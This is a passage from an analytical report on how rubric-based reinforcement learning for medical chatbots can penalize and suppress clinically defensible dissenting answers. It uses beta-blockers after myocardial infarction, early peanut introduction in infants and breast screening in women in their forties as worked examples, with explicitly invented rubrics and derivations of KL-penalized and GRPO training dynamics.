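Researchers have offered several explanations for the split. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* points to BETAMI-DANBLOCK's broader main outcome. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* notes that BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and that its patients used other protective drugs, such as high-intensity statins, less often than those in REBOOT. That would have left more risk for a beta-blocker to reduce. These explanations are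 plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

Kristensen and colleagues then pooled individual records from these trials and from CAPITAL-RCT, a small Japanese trial. They included only the 17,801 patients with a preserved ejection fraction. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of patients assigned to a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). For death alone it was 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21), and for heart attacks 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03).

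This is the best evidence on the question, but it does not quite settle it. The lower end of the interval, a hazard ratio of 0.87, would mean a 13% reduction. Patients not taking the drug had 2.45 events per 100 patients a year, so that reduction would mean about 3 fewer events a year among 1,000 patients. The upper end would mean about 2 more. Between 11% and 18% of patients had also switched groups within a year, which tends to hide a small benefit or harm.

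For patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, however, the evidence favors beta-blockers, though there is much less of it. A separate pooled analysis of 1,885 such patients, which Cosentino and colleagues also review, found a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) for the same combined outcome.

### Stopping is a different question from starting

ABYSS, a French trial, tested whether patients already taking a beta-blocker could safely stop. Its report, *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction*, describes 3,698 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40% who were randomly assigned, a median of 2.9 years after their heart attacks, to stop or continue. The investigators aimed to show that stopping was noninferior, which here meant less than 3 percentage points worse even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

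The trial did not show this. Over a median of three years, 23.8% of the patients who stopped taking beta-blockers died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for cardiovascular reasons, compared with 21.1% of those who continued, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Healio (2024) quotes the investigator Johanne Silvain as saying that stopping also raised blood pressure and resting heart rate and did not improve quality of life.

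A later trial, SMART-DECISION, reached the opposite conclusion in patients who had taken the drug for at least a year (hazard ratio for stopping 0.80, 0.57 to 1.13). When researchers pooled the two trials, stopping narrowly met the test of noninferiority, with a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.97 to 1.24) against a preset limit of 1.25. For death, heart attack or admission for heart failure, the ratio was 1.01. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that hospital admissions may explain some of the bad result in ABYSS, because patients and doctors knew who had stopped and may have acted on it.

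A rubric writer could easily stretch the evidence from ABYSS by citing it to support prescribing beta-blockers to new patients. Someone who has taken the drug for three years may have reactions to stopping it that someone who never started would not have.

### What the guidelines recommend in late 2026

The 2025 American guideline for acute coronary syndromes, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, recommends an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours for every patient without a contraindication, whatever the ejection fraction. The recommendation is class 1 with level A evidence, the top rating on both scales. Its writers acknowledged REDUCE-AMI but kept the recommendation.

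The American guideline for chronic coronary disease is more tentative about long-term use. It gives a weak recommendation (class 2b) that doctors may reassess after the first year whether a stable patient with a preserved ejection fraction still needs the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *To Continue or Not Continue* (2024) describes the guidance more strongly, as advice against continuing the drug beyond a year to improve outcomes in such patients. Two physicians working from American guidance could therefore write quite different criteria about long-term treatment.

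The 2023 European guideline gives beta-blockers a class I recommendation when the ejection fraction is 40% or less, and a weaker class IIa when it is higher. The 2026 European heart failure guideline adds a class I recommendation for people with an ejection fraction below 50% who have early heart disease but no symptoms. No guideline has yet incorporated the REBOOT or BETAMI-DANBLOCK trials, according to Cosentino and colleagues.

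Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that the guidelines should stop recommending routine long-term beta-blockers for patients with a preserved ejection fraction and no other reason to take them. Jernberg was a senior investigator on REDUCE-AMI and a co-author of the pooled analysis, so the view is informed but not neutral.

### A patient for whom both answers are defensible

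Suppose a user asks which long-term medicines a 62-year-old man should take after a heart attack. He has a stent, an ejection fraction of 58% and normal blood pressure. He has no chest pain, heart failure or abnormal rhythm.

A doctor who prescribes a beta-blocker can cite the American class 1 recommendation and the BETAMI-DANBLOCK result. The pooled analysis also does not rule out a small benefit, perhaps concentrated in the first year, when the hazard ratio was 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). The drug is familiar, and the man and his doctor can reconsider it after a year.

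A doctor who leaves out the beta-blocker can cite the pooled analysis, which included BETAMI-DANBLOCK's own patients with a preserved ejection fraction. Beta-blockers can cause fatigue, dizziness, low blood pressure, a slow heartbeat and sexual dysfunction. If the likely benefit is very small or zero, sparing a patient these effects is good medical practice. The European class IIa recommendation also gives doctors more discretion to make this choice than the American one.

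The second answer is defensible only if it states its conditions. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, about half of the people screened were ineligible, mostly because they already had another reason to take a beta-blocker, such as atrial fibrillation or uncontrolled high blood pressure. Telling heart attack patients in general that they don't need the drug would be wrong for many of them.

The strength of the dissenting answer also depends on the date. Before REDUCE-AMI, the case for leaving the drug out for this man rested largely on the age of the evidence. That large trial strengthened the case in April 2024, and the pooled analysis strengthened it again in November 2025. Over the same period, the case for leaving the drug out weakened for patients whose hearts pump slightly less well, such as those with an ejection fraction of 45%.

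### A constructed rubric

The following rubric is invented for illustration. Its author relies on the American guideline and gives the beta-blocker 8 points, a score that on PRBench's scale means an answer fails without it. The columns show the points that three answers to the question about the 62-year-old would earn. All three meet the uncontroversial criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Recommends the drug | Calls it unnecessary | Does not mention it |
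|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a beta-blocker | +8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| States that a beta-blocker is unnecessary | −7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Recommends the other standard drugs | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arranges follow-up | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 24 | | 24 | 9 | 16 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.667 |

Under the normalized reward formula, avoiding a fault earns as many points as the fault's weight. The answer that recommends the drug therefore scores 24/24, or 1.0, and the one that calls it unnecessary scores 9/24, or 0.375. The answers differ on a single clinical decision, but the rubric penalizes the second answer twice, once for not recommending the drug and once for saying why. Without the −7 criterion, the second answer would score 9/17, or 0.53. Under HealthBench's own test formula, the full rubric gives it a net 2 points out of 17, or 0.12.

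The rubric scores the answer that never mentions beta-blockers higher than the one that discusses them, even though a patient would learn more from the explanation and could show it to his cardiologist.

A developer can create the same double penalty without negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues labeled criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfall. One version of their method weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. If one beta-blocker line were essential, the other a pitfall, and the remaining two lines important, the dissenting answer would score 1.4/3.3, or 0.42. In another version, a judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating. That judge might notice that two lines concern the same decision, but the procedure doesn't ensure it.

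### Where training ends up with a penalty for drift

Suppose that before training, the model recommends the drug in 70% of its answers to this question and calls it unnecessary in the other 30%. The usual objective, given earlier, sets the reward against a KL penalty of strength β. For one question, this means choosing the probabilities π(*y*) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

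subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. So the quantity

$$r(y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

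$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{alternative})}{\pi^*(\text{consensus})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{alternative})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{consensus})}\times e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$$

The gap is the difference in reward, 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Training multiplies the odds of the alternative by exp(−gap/β). If the alternative starts with a 30% share, its odds are 3 to 7, or 0.429. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is exp(−3.125), or 0.044, which lowers the odds to 0.019 and the share to about 1.8%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 0.0019 and the share falls to about 0.08%.

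The next table repeats the calculation for two milder rubrics. One drops the −7 line, and the other also cuts the first criterion from 8 points to 1. All the shares start at 30%.

| β | Full rubric (gap 0.625) | Without the −7 line (gap 0.471) | One point for the drug (gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 21.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 20.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 0.39% | 13.6% |

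Because the score gap is in an exponent, a modest gap can greatly change how often users hear an answer. At a β of 0.1, penalizing the alternative twice makes it about a fifth as common as penalizing it once does. If β is zero, the best policy never gives the alternative, however small the gap.

Training can also make a model more likely to omit the drug without comment than to explain that it is unnecessary, even if the explanation was more common at the start. Suppose the model starts by recommending the drug in 60% of its answers, calling it unnecessary in 30% and not mentioning it in 10%. With β at 0.2, answers that call the drug unnecessary fall to about 2.1%, while those that don't mention it fall to about 3.0%.

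These figures come from arithmetic, not from a training run. They assume that, except in the example with silence, every answer is one of two kinds and all answers of a kind get the same reward. They also assume that training reaches the optimum with β fixed, and that training on other questions doesn't affect the model's answers to this one. The last assumption is the least realistic. A model trains on thousands of questions at once, and what it learns from them could make it lose the dissenting answer faster (if most of their rubrics also reward the guideline) or more slowly (if some reward careful dissent).

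Occasional grading errors have a smaller effect. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader GPT-4o-mini gave credit that stronger models would not have given in about 10% of its verdicts on medical criteria. If a grader wrongly credited one dissenting answer in ten with recommending the drug, the average gap would fall from 0.625 to 0.592. With β at 0.2, the alternative would end at 2.2% instead of 1.8%.

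### Why a small weight may not help

The table suggests a simple remedy, which is to give a contested criterion few points. GRPO, the training method described earlier, can cancel that remedy, because it does not use the raw reward. It converts each reward *R*ᵢ in a group of answers into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

The numerator compares the answer's score with the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it also removes information about the size of the gap.

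If six answers in a group of eight recommend the beta-blocker, two call it unnecessary, and all eight otherwise score the same, the full rubric gives each of the six a reward of 1.0 and each of the two a reward of 0.375. The mean is 0.844 and the standard deviation is 0.271. Each dissenting answer therefore has an advantage of (0.375 − 0.844)/0.271, or −1.73, and each consensus answer has an advantage of +0.58.

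Now use the mildest rubric, in which the drug is worth one point out of ten. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. The dissenting answers again get (0.9 − 0.975)/0.0433, or −1.73. In general, if a fraction *p* of the group dissents, then

$$A_{\text{alternative}} = \frac{-(1-p)\,\text{gap}}{\text{gap}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The gap cancels, so any nonzero weight has the same effect. The push against each dissenting answer depends only on how many the group contains. It grows as they become rarer, and a single one among eight gets −2.65.

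The KL penalty limits this less in the usual form of GRPO than the previous table suggests. That form divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group but does not divide the penalty, so the penalty works against advantages rather than raw rewards. With six answers of one kind and two of the other, the advantages of the two kinds differ by 2.31 whether their rewards differ by 0.625 or 0.1. The 20.6% in the table's last column therefore applies to the plain objective, and a developer using GRPO should expect a lower figure.

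The result depends on the answers scoring the same on every other criterion. Suppose their rewards also vary for unrelated reasons, such as whether they arrange follow-up, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A dissenting answer's advantage is then about −1.39 with the full rubric and −0.37 with the mildest one. Lowering the contested criterion's weight now reduces the penalty, because that criterion accounts for only part of the spread in rewards. But this protection probably weakens during training. As the model learns to meet the uncontroversial criteria nearly every time, its answers differ less on them, and the contested criterion accounts for more of the variation.

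The result also depends on the software. Some versions calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of answers, which changes −1.73 to −1.62. Others don't divide by the standard deviation at all, so a low weight does reduce the push.

The push also stops whenever every answer in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. When dissenting answers make up 30% of the total, about 6% of groups of eight contain none. At 1.8%, about 86% contain none, so most groups no longer push against dissenting answers, and the last few may persist for some time.

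The same scarcity makes the loss hard to reverse. Even if the American guideline changes and the rubric's author rewrites the criterion, GRPO can reward the alternative only when the model produces it. At 0.08%, the alternative appears in about one answer in 1,200. With 16 answers per question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' training, only about one group in 76 would contain an example to reinforce.

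## Peanut in infancy: advice that was reversed

Experts still disagree about beta-blockers after a heart attack, but the question of when to feed peanut to babies is more settled. Around 2000, British and American guidelines advised parents of allergy-prone infants to withhold peanut until the age of three. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended giving it to the infants at highest risk from as early as four months. The evidence was published in stages with known dates, so we can estimate when an answer recommending early peanut became defensible.

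Suppose the parents of a five-month-old with severe eczema ask when their baby can eat peanut. An early-peanut answer advises an allergy test, a first taste under medical supervision and, if the baby doesn't react, smooth peanut butter or a similar food regularly. The rubrics below are invented. Each has 12 points for uncontroversial criteria, such as treating the eczema and avoiding whole nuts, and the early-peanut answer earns all 12. The rubrics differ only in their lines about when to start peanut, which change with the rubric's date.

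### 1998 to 2007: official advice to wait

In 1998 the British Department of Health advised that infants with a family history of allergy should avoid peanut until they were three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommended that high-risk infants wait until age one for cow's milk, two for eggs, and three for peanuts, other nuts and fish. The idea was that avoiding an allergen early in life would make a child less likely to become allergic to it.

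The evidence for delaying peanut was thin. Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, describes studies in which infants who drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late had less eczema than infants on unrestricted diets. This result concerns eczema rather than peanut allergy, and because the diets changed several things at once, the studies could not isolate the effect of delaying peanut.

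Still, a careful allergist had good reason to follow the advice. Children rarely outgrow peanut allergy, and it is the leading cause of death from food allergy. Waiting three years seemed to have very little downside for a child. The allergist might have given 8 points for advising no peanut before age three and deducted 8 for recommending it in infancy. Under the normalized formula, the early-peanut answer would score 12/28, or 0.43, and the expected answer would score 1.

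In 2000, advising parents to feed peanut to a baby with severe eczema was not defensible, because no study in people had shown that doing so prevents allergy. Anyone who gave that advice then was right by luck. An allergist could have argued that the case for waiting was weak and that parents need not worry about an accidental taste, but neither point was evidence for deliberately feeding peanut to these babies.

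Opinion began to shift over the next few years, as observational studies suggested that delay did not protect children. In December 2006, when British guidance was still to avoid early peanut, a London team began enrolling infants in a randomized trial of it, with a research ethics committee's approval. Such a trial is ethical only if experts don't know which option is better, so some experts evidently considered the question open. But the committee had approved feeding peanut after a skin test and a supervised first dose, which is much narrower than general advice to parents.

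### 2008: guidelines withdraw the old advice

The AAP dropped its advice to delay in 2008, and Britain did the same in 2009. The AAP did not replace it with a recommended age for starting allergenic foods, as NEJM Clinician notes.

That November, *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence* (Du Toit, Katz and colleagues, 2008) compared 5,171 Jewish schoolchildren in Britain with 5,615 in Israel. The prevalence of peanut allergy was 1.85% in Britain and 0.17% in Israel. Because the children had similar ancestry, genetic differences were less likely to explain the gap. At nine months old, 69% of Israeli infants were eating peanut, compared with 10% in Britain, according to Newswise's *early peanut consumption may prevent allergy*.

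A tenfold gap is hard to dismiss, but the study was observational, and the two countries differ in many ways besides infant snacks. FoodNavigator's *Early peanut exposure may reduce chances of allergy* (2008) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "current recommendations should remain unchanged" until trial results were available.

An American allergist writing a rubric at the end of 2008 could no longer reasonably require a three-year wait. A sensible rubric would give 5 points for explaining that the evidence does not support delaying peanut past four to six months, and deduct 6 for recommending early peanut to prevent allergy. An answer that recommended early peanut but also gave the explanation would score 17/23, or 0.74. The deduction was reasonable because the researchers with the best evidence for early feeding had themselves asked for no change in policy.

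But by then an answer recommending early peanut was probably defensible too, provided it included the test and the supervised first dose and said that no trial had yet confirmed the benefit. A specialist could cite the tenfold difference, the avoidance studies that had shown no benefit, and the trial already under way. The authors' caution counts against this view, though less than it first appears to, because they were discussing recommendations for whole populations. A specialist who tests one baby and watches the first feeding takes a much smaller risk.

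The case grew a little stronger in 2012, when the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology issued practical advice on how and when to introduce the main allergenic foods. *Primary prevention of allergic disease through nutritional interventions* allowed solid foods from four to six months and listed reasons to consult an allergist first, but it did not recommend early peanut as prevention. AAFP's *Early Peanut Introduction and Prevention of Peanut Allergy in High-Risk Infants* notes that under guidelines of this period there was no need to wait beyond four to six months, but they did not specifically recommend peanut for high-risk infants at that age.

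### 2015: the LEAP trial

Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues published the results of the London trial, LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), in February 2015 as *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. The trial enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The guidelines had usually defined high risk more broadly, as having a parent or sibling with an allergic disease.

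Each infant first had a skin-prick test, which measures any bump that forms after a little peanut extract is pricked into the skin. The team excluded 76 infants with bumps larger than 4 mm because they were probably already allergic. It then randomly assigned the others to avoid peanut until the age of five or to eat about 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over at least three meals. Most infants in the peanut-eating group ate Bamba, an Israeli snack of peanut butter and puffed maize. They had their first serving in the clinic, and the team told those who reacted to avoid peanut but kept them in the main analysis.

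At age five, nearly all the children ate a supervised test dose of peanut. The last column, from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, gives the number of infants who must eat peanut early to prevent one case of allergy.

| Skin test at the start | Children analyzed | Allergic, avoided peanut | Allergic, ate peanut | Infants per case prevented |
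|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bump | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Bump of 1–4 mm | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |
| Both groups | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |

The confidence intervals are wide, but both exclude zero. The reduction was 11.8 percentage points (3.4 to 20.3) among infants with no bump and 24.7 points (4.9 to 43.3) among those with a small one. Ninety-eight percent of the children completed follow-up, and the results held even under worst-case assumptions about those with missing data. Parents knew which group their child was in because Bamba had no placebo, but that knowledge would be unlikely to produce a difference this large on a supervised food test.

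*Effect of Avoidance on Peanut Allergy after Early Peanut Consumption* (Du Toit, Sayre and colleagues, 2016) followed the children through 12 months without peanut and found that the protection lasted. Medicine Today's *Peanut introduction in infancy shown to prevent peanut allergy into adolescence* describes a later follow-up in which the benefit persisted.

After LEAP, it was no longer reasonable for a criterion to deduct points for recommending early peanut for such infants. In 2015, ten professional organizations, including the AAP, issued a joint statement on early introduction. An expert panel sponsored by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases issued the formal American guideline in 2017. For infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, it recommends introducing peanut as early as four to six months, after an allergy evaluation, as *Parental Understanding and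 Implementation of Early Peanut Introduction* summarizes.

A 2017 rubric might therefore give 8 points for recommending peanut from four to six months of age after an evaluation, and deduct 8 for advising avoidance. Out of 28 possible points, the early-peanut answer now earns all 28 (a score of 1.0), and the avoidance answer, which was correct in 2000, earns 12 (0.43). An answer that recommends early peanut but skips the evaluation earns 20 (0.71).

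For infants without eczema or food allergy, *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* is less demanding. It suggests introducing peanut freely with other solids, according to the family's preferences. The evidence for this advice is weaker because LEAP did not include these infants. The panel reasoned that the biology should be similar and expected early introduction in this group to contribute modestly to lowering peanut allergy overall.

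### Allergy rates since the guidelines changed

Australian parents took up the new advice quickly. In Melbourne, 88% of parents surveyed in 2018–2019 had introduced peanut in their child's first year, up from 28% in 2007–2011, according to InSight+'s *early peanut exposure embraced by aussie parents*. But peanut allergy among infants fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

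A study published in November 2026 followed children from both periods to age six and found a clearer change. Khusainov (2026), in *Арахис и яйцо в первый год жизни* ("Peanut and egg in the first year of life"), reports that about 6.5% of the earlier group had a food allergy, compared with 4.5% of the later one. Most of the fall was in peanut and cashew allergy. In a separate Australian comparison of babies who had a close relative with an allergic disease, peanut allergy was about one-fifth as common among those whose families had received the updated guidelines, according to The Kids Research Institute Australia's *peanuts and eggs reduces allergy risks*.

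Researchers in the United States compared the health records of about 125,000 children from before and after the guidelines. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) reports that diagnosed peanut allergy in children under three fell from 0.79% to 0.45%. The researchers identified allergies from diagnosis codes and prescriptions for epinephrine injectors, so they may have missed some cases. An editorial cautioned that it may be too soon to credit the guidelines. Keet, an allergy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that the result was a little surprising, partly because many families had not fully followed the advice.

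These studies compare generations, which may also differ in other ways. Together they suggest that the guidelines have reduced peanut allergy, but by much less than the 81% seen in LEAP. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since LEAP enrolled infants at very high risk and its staff telephoned families every week until the child's first birthday. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* cites a model in which peanut allergy would fall by up to 77% if every infant ate peanut early, but no country has come close to testing that.

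### When both positions were reasonable

How long the criterion and the early-peanut answer were both reasonable depends on what the criterion penalized. A criterion requiring parents to wait until age three lost its basis in the United States in 2008 and in Britain in 2009. If the early-peanut answer became defensible with the Israel–Britain comparison in November 2008, the two overlapped only in Britain, for about a year.

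A criterion against recommending early peanut as prevention remained reasonable for much longer, until LEAP's results came out in February 2015, so the overlap was a little over six years.

The end of that interval is clearer than its beginning. Someone persuaded by the ethics committee's approval might start it in 2006. Someone who accepts only randomized evidence for feeding an allergen to a high-risk baby would start it when LEAP reported, which leaves no interval. November 2008 seems the best choice, because specialists then first had substantial human evidence that other specialists would recognize. But that date applies only to the cautious version of the answer. Telling parents to start peanut at home without a test was not defensible for these infants in 2008, and the 2017 guideline still advises an evaluation first.

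Guideline documents are an imperfect way to date the end of the interval. The AAP did not replace its 2008 report until 2019, when Greer, Sicherer and Burks (2019), in *The Effects of Early Nutritional Interventions on the Development of Atopic Disease*, brought it up to date. For four years after LEAP, a rubric author could have cited the academy's most recent full report on the subject and still penalized the better answer. (Dating each criterion is one proposed remedy, which a later section examines.)

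### Was the penalty worth its cost?

Before the LEAP trial, there was a serious case for penalizing answers that recommended early peanut. Of the 319 infants assigned to eat peanut in the trial, 7 reacted to the first serving. *The Role of Diet Diversity and Diet Indices on Allergy Outcomes* reports that these were 6 of the 47 infants with a small bump on the skin test and 1 of the 272 with none. The reactions mostly affected the skin, and antihistamines or an oral steroid were enough to treat them.

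Parents following a chatbot's advice at home would not have had the skin test or the clinic. If 1,000 infants like those LEAP screened had started peanut this way, about 91 would have been infants the trial would have excluded for large bumps on the skin test. At the trial's rate, about 20 of the other 909 would have reacted to the first serving. If all 91 had reacted too, the total would have been about 110, and some of those reactions could have been severe.

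Before 2015, no one knew that early feeding would prevent allergy, either. If the theory behind the 2000 advice had been correct, a model recommending peanut to every family would have caused lifelong allergies on a large scale. A doctor who departs from a guideline sees the patient again and can change course, but a chatbot usually doesn't find out what happened.

Continued avoidance did more harm than early feeding. If early feeding lowered the rate of peanut allergy at age five by 14 percentage points, as it did in LEAP, about 127 fewer of the same 909 infants would have the allergy at that age. Many reactions at a first serving probably reveal an allergy that already exists. Of the 7 infants who reacted in the trial, 4 were still allergic at five even though they had avoided peanut in the meantime. Earlier feeding would therefore move some reactions into infancy without adding to the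 total. This may partly explain why *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* found more emergency visits by infants in the years of early introduction, although the study reports only correlations.

The harm from avoidance is also harder to notice. If a baby breaks out in hives after eating peanut on a model's advice, the failure is obvious and the parents will complain. But an allergy that develops after three years of avoidance looks as if it was always going to happen. Rubric authors who learn from visible failures will tend to penalize advice that risks an immediate reaction more heavily than advice that risks causing an allergy through avoidance.

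On balance, the penalty was justified in 2000. From late 2008 it was still justified for advice that skipped the test, but it was too broad when it also applied to early-peanut advice that included the test. The rubric could have deducted the 6 points only for recommending peanut to this baby without an evaluation. The answer that included the test would then have scored 23/23, and the version that skipped it would still have scored 17/23.

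Training would have made the broader penalty more harmful than the score of 0.74 suggests. Suppose a model gave the early-peanut answer 10% of the time before training, and the expected answer otherwise. Under the plain objective from the beta-blocker example, with β at 0.2, the 2008 rubric would cut that share to about 2.9%, and the 2000 rubric to about 0.6%. A model trained on either rubric and still in use when the LEAP results came out would rarely have given parents the answer the trial had just supported.

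## Mammography from age 40: guidelines that disagree at the same time

Experts disagree about how much routine mammograms help women in their forties and about how much benefit would justify the harms. Trials may therefore never fully settle whether to screen these women, although a trial did settle when to feed peanut to high-risk babies. In the spring of 2024, American and Canadian panels published opposite advice on screening a month apart. A physician in either country could reasonably turn their own panel's advice into a rubric criterion that penalizes answers that follow the other panel's.

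The advice below is for women at average risk, which excludes those with symptoms, a previous breast cancer, a high-risk inherited mutation or an extensive family history.

### What each body advises for women aged 40 to 49

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel on preventive care, recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Its *Clinician Summary* (2024) gives this a grade of B, meaning that the panel is at least moderately certain that the net benefit is at least moderate. The panel issued the recommendation on April 30, 2024, and it was still posted in September 2026. The panel had previously treated screening in the forties as an individual decision. The new grade triggered wider insurance coverage, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*.

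The American Cancer Society's October 2015 guideline strongly recommends that women start mammograms at 45. It also makes a weaker, "qualified" recommendation that women aged 40 to 44 should have the option of yearly mammograms. The society's Richard Wender said that by 45 "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms" (The Verge Today, 2015).

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer Update Draft Recommendations* (2024) suggest against systematically screening women aged 40 to 49. This recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of very low certainty. A woman who still wants screening after hearing about the benefits and harms should be able to have it every two to three years.

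Work on the Canadian draft guideline stopped in March 2025, and Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) confirms that the old task force will not finish it. rdnewsNOW's *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (2026) reports that the suspension followed controversy over the advice for women under 50. A new committee replaced the task force on June 10, 2026, and Rethink Breast Cancer, a patient group, expects breast screening to be one of its first priorities. The task force's website lists its 2011 and 2018 guidelines as no longer current, which leaves the draft as its latest advice. The Conversation's *Ignoring reason and evidence*, an article by critics of the draft, says that most provinces had already introduced or promised screening from 40 when the draft came out.

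In England, the National Health Service offers screening every three years to women aged 50 to 71, according to Parallel Parliament's *Breast Cancer*. The service has no graded recommendation for women in their forties and does not routinely invite them. The University of Oxford reports that in 2012 an independent panel called the effect of screening outside the ages of about 50 to 70 "very uncertain". The university's AgeX trial tests screening in women slightly younger and older than the usual range. The university expects to publish the first results on deaths in 2027–28 and the final ones in 2032–33.

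American doctors also disagree. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, published *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females*. The guideline advises doctors to discuss risk, values and preferences with women aged 40 to 49 and keeps 50 as the age to start routine screening. Two radiology societies objected that the advice relied on "outdated and hyperbolic information", according to The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*.

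### The estimates behind the advice

The Canadian draft gives its estimates per 1,000 women over ten years. The figures for women in their fifties are based on screening that starts at 50.

| Per 1,000 women over ten years | Aged 40–49 | Aged 50–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths averted, from randomized trials | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Breast cancer deaths averted, from observational studies | 0.79–0.94 | 1.45–1.72 |
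| False positives (further tests, but no cancer) | 368 | 366 |
| False positives that include a biopsy | 55 | 46 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 2 | 2 |

An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have caused symptoms or death, so treating it can only do harm.

The true number of deaths averted probably lies between the trial and observational figures. Trials count every woman invited, including those who never attend, so they tend to understate the benefit of being screened. Observational studies tend to overstate it, because women who attend differ from those who don't.

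The US panel relied more on modeling. The teams it commissioned estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would avert 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening every two years. The estimate from Canada's model was 0.52. Breast cancer is more common among American women in their forties, with 172 cases per 100,000 in 2019 compared with 141 in Canada, but raising the Canadian estimate in proportion only brings it to 0.64. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from other assumptions in the models. For screening from 40 to 74, the US models predicted 1,376 false positives and 14 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women, although estimates of overdiagnosis ranged from 4 to 37 across the models.

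Experts also interpret the same trial differently. The UK Age trial randomly assigned 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 to yearly mammograms until age 48 or to no screening before age 50. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that starting screening at 40 can save lives. Wise (2020), in *Breast cancer*, quotes experts who called that claim misleading and argued that treatment has improved greatly since the trial began in 1990.

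### How much benefit is enough

People who accept the same estimates must still decide whether the benefit is worth the harms. The Canadian task force set thresholds for an important effect: 1 death averted per 1,000 women (or 0.5, in a second analysis), 150 false positives, 15 biopsies and 5 overdiagnosed cancers. Its working group, patients and outside experts chose these numbers by judgment. For women in their forties, the trial estimate of 0.27 deaths averted is below both mortality thresholds, while false positives and biopsies far exceed their thresholds. With a mortality threshold of 0.25, the same trials would have shown an important benefit, and no study could prove that threshold wrong.

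The draft suggests screening women in their fifties even though false positives and biopsies exceed their thresholds in that group too. One reason is that the benefit is nearly twice as large as for women in their forties, and another is that the two groups seem to weigh benefits and harms differently. In some studies, women considered a scenario in which screening 1,000 women averted 0.5 deaths and led to 239 to 330 false positives and 2 to 10 overdiagnosed cancers. A majority of women in their forties did not think the benefits outweighed the harms, but a large majority of those in their fifties did. This evidence is low-certainty, and none of it comes from Canada.

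Other studies asked women aged 40 and over how much harm they would accept to prevent one death. Most would accept up to six overdiagnosed cancers, or a few hundred false positives that included 10 to 15 biopsies. Dividing the draft's own figures for women in their forties gives the actual price:

| Harm per death averted, ages 40–49 | Using the trial estimate | Using the highest observational estimate |
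|---|---|---|
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 7 | 2 |
| False positives | 1,360 | 390 |
| Biopsies among them | 200 | 58 |

Most women would accept the lower estimate of overdiagnosis, but the higher one is slightly more than most would accept, so it matters which is right. On both estimates, the number of biopsies is well above what most women said they would accept. But preferences vary widely, and a woman who has watched a relative die of breast cancer may gladly accept 200 biopsies in a group of women that includes her to avert one death.

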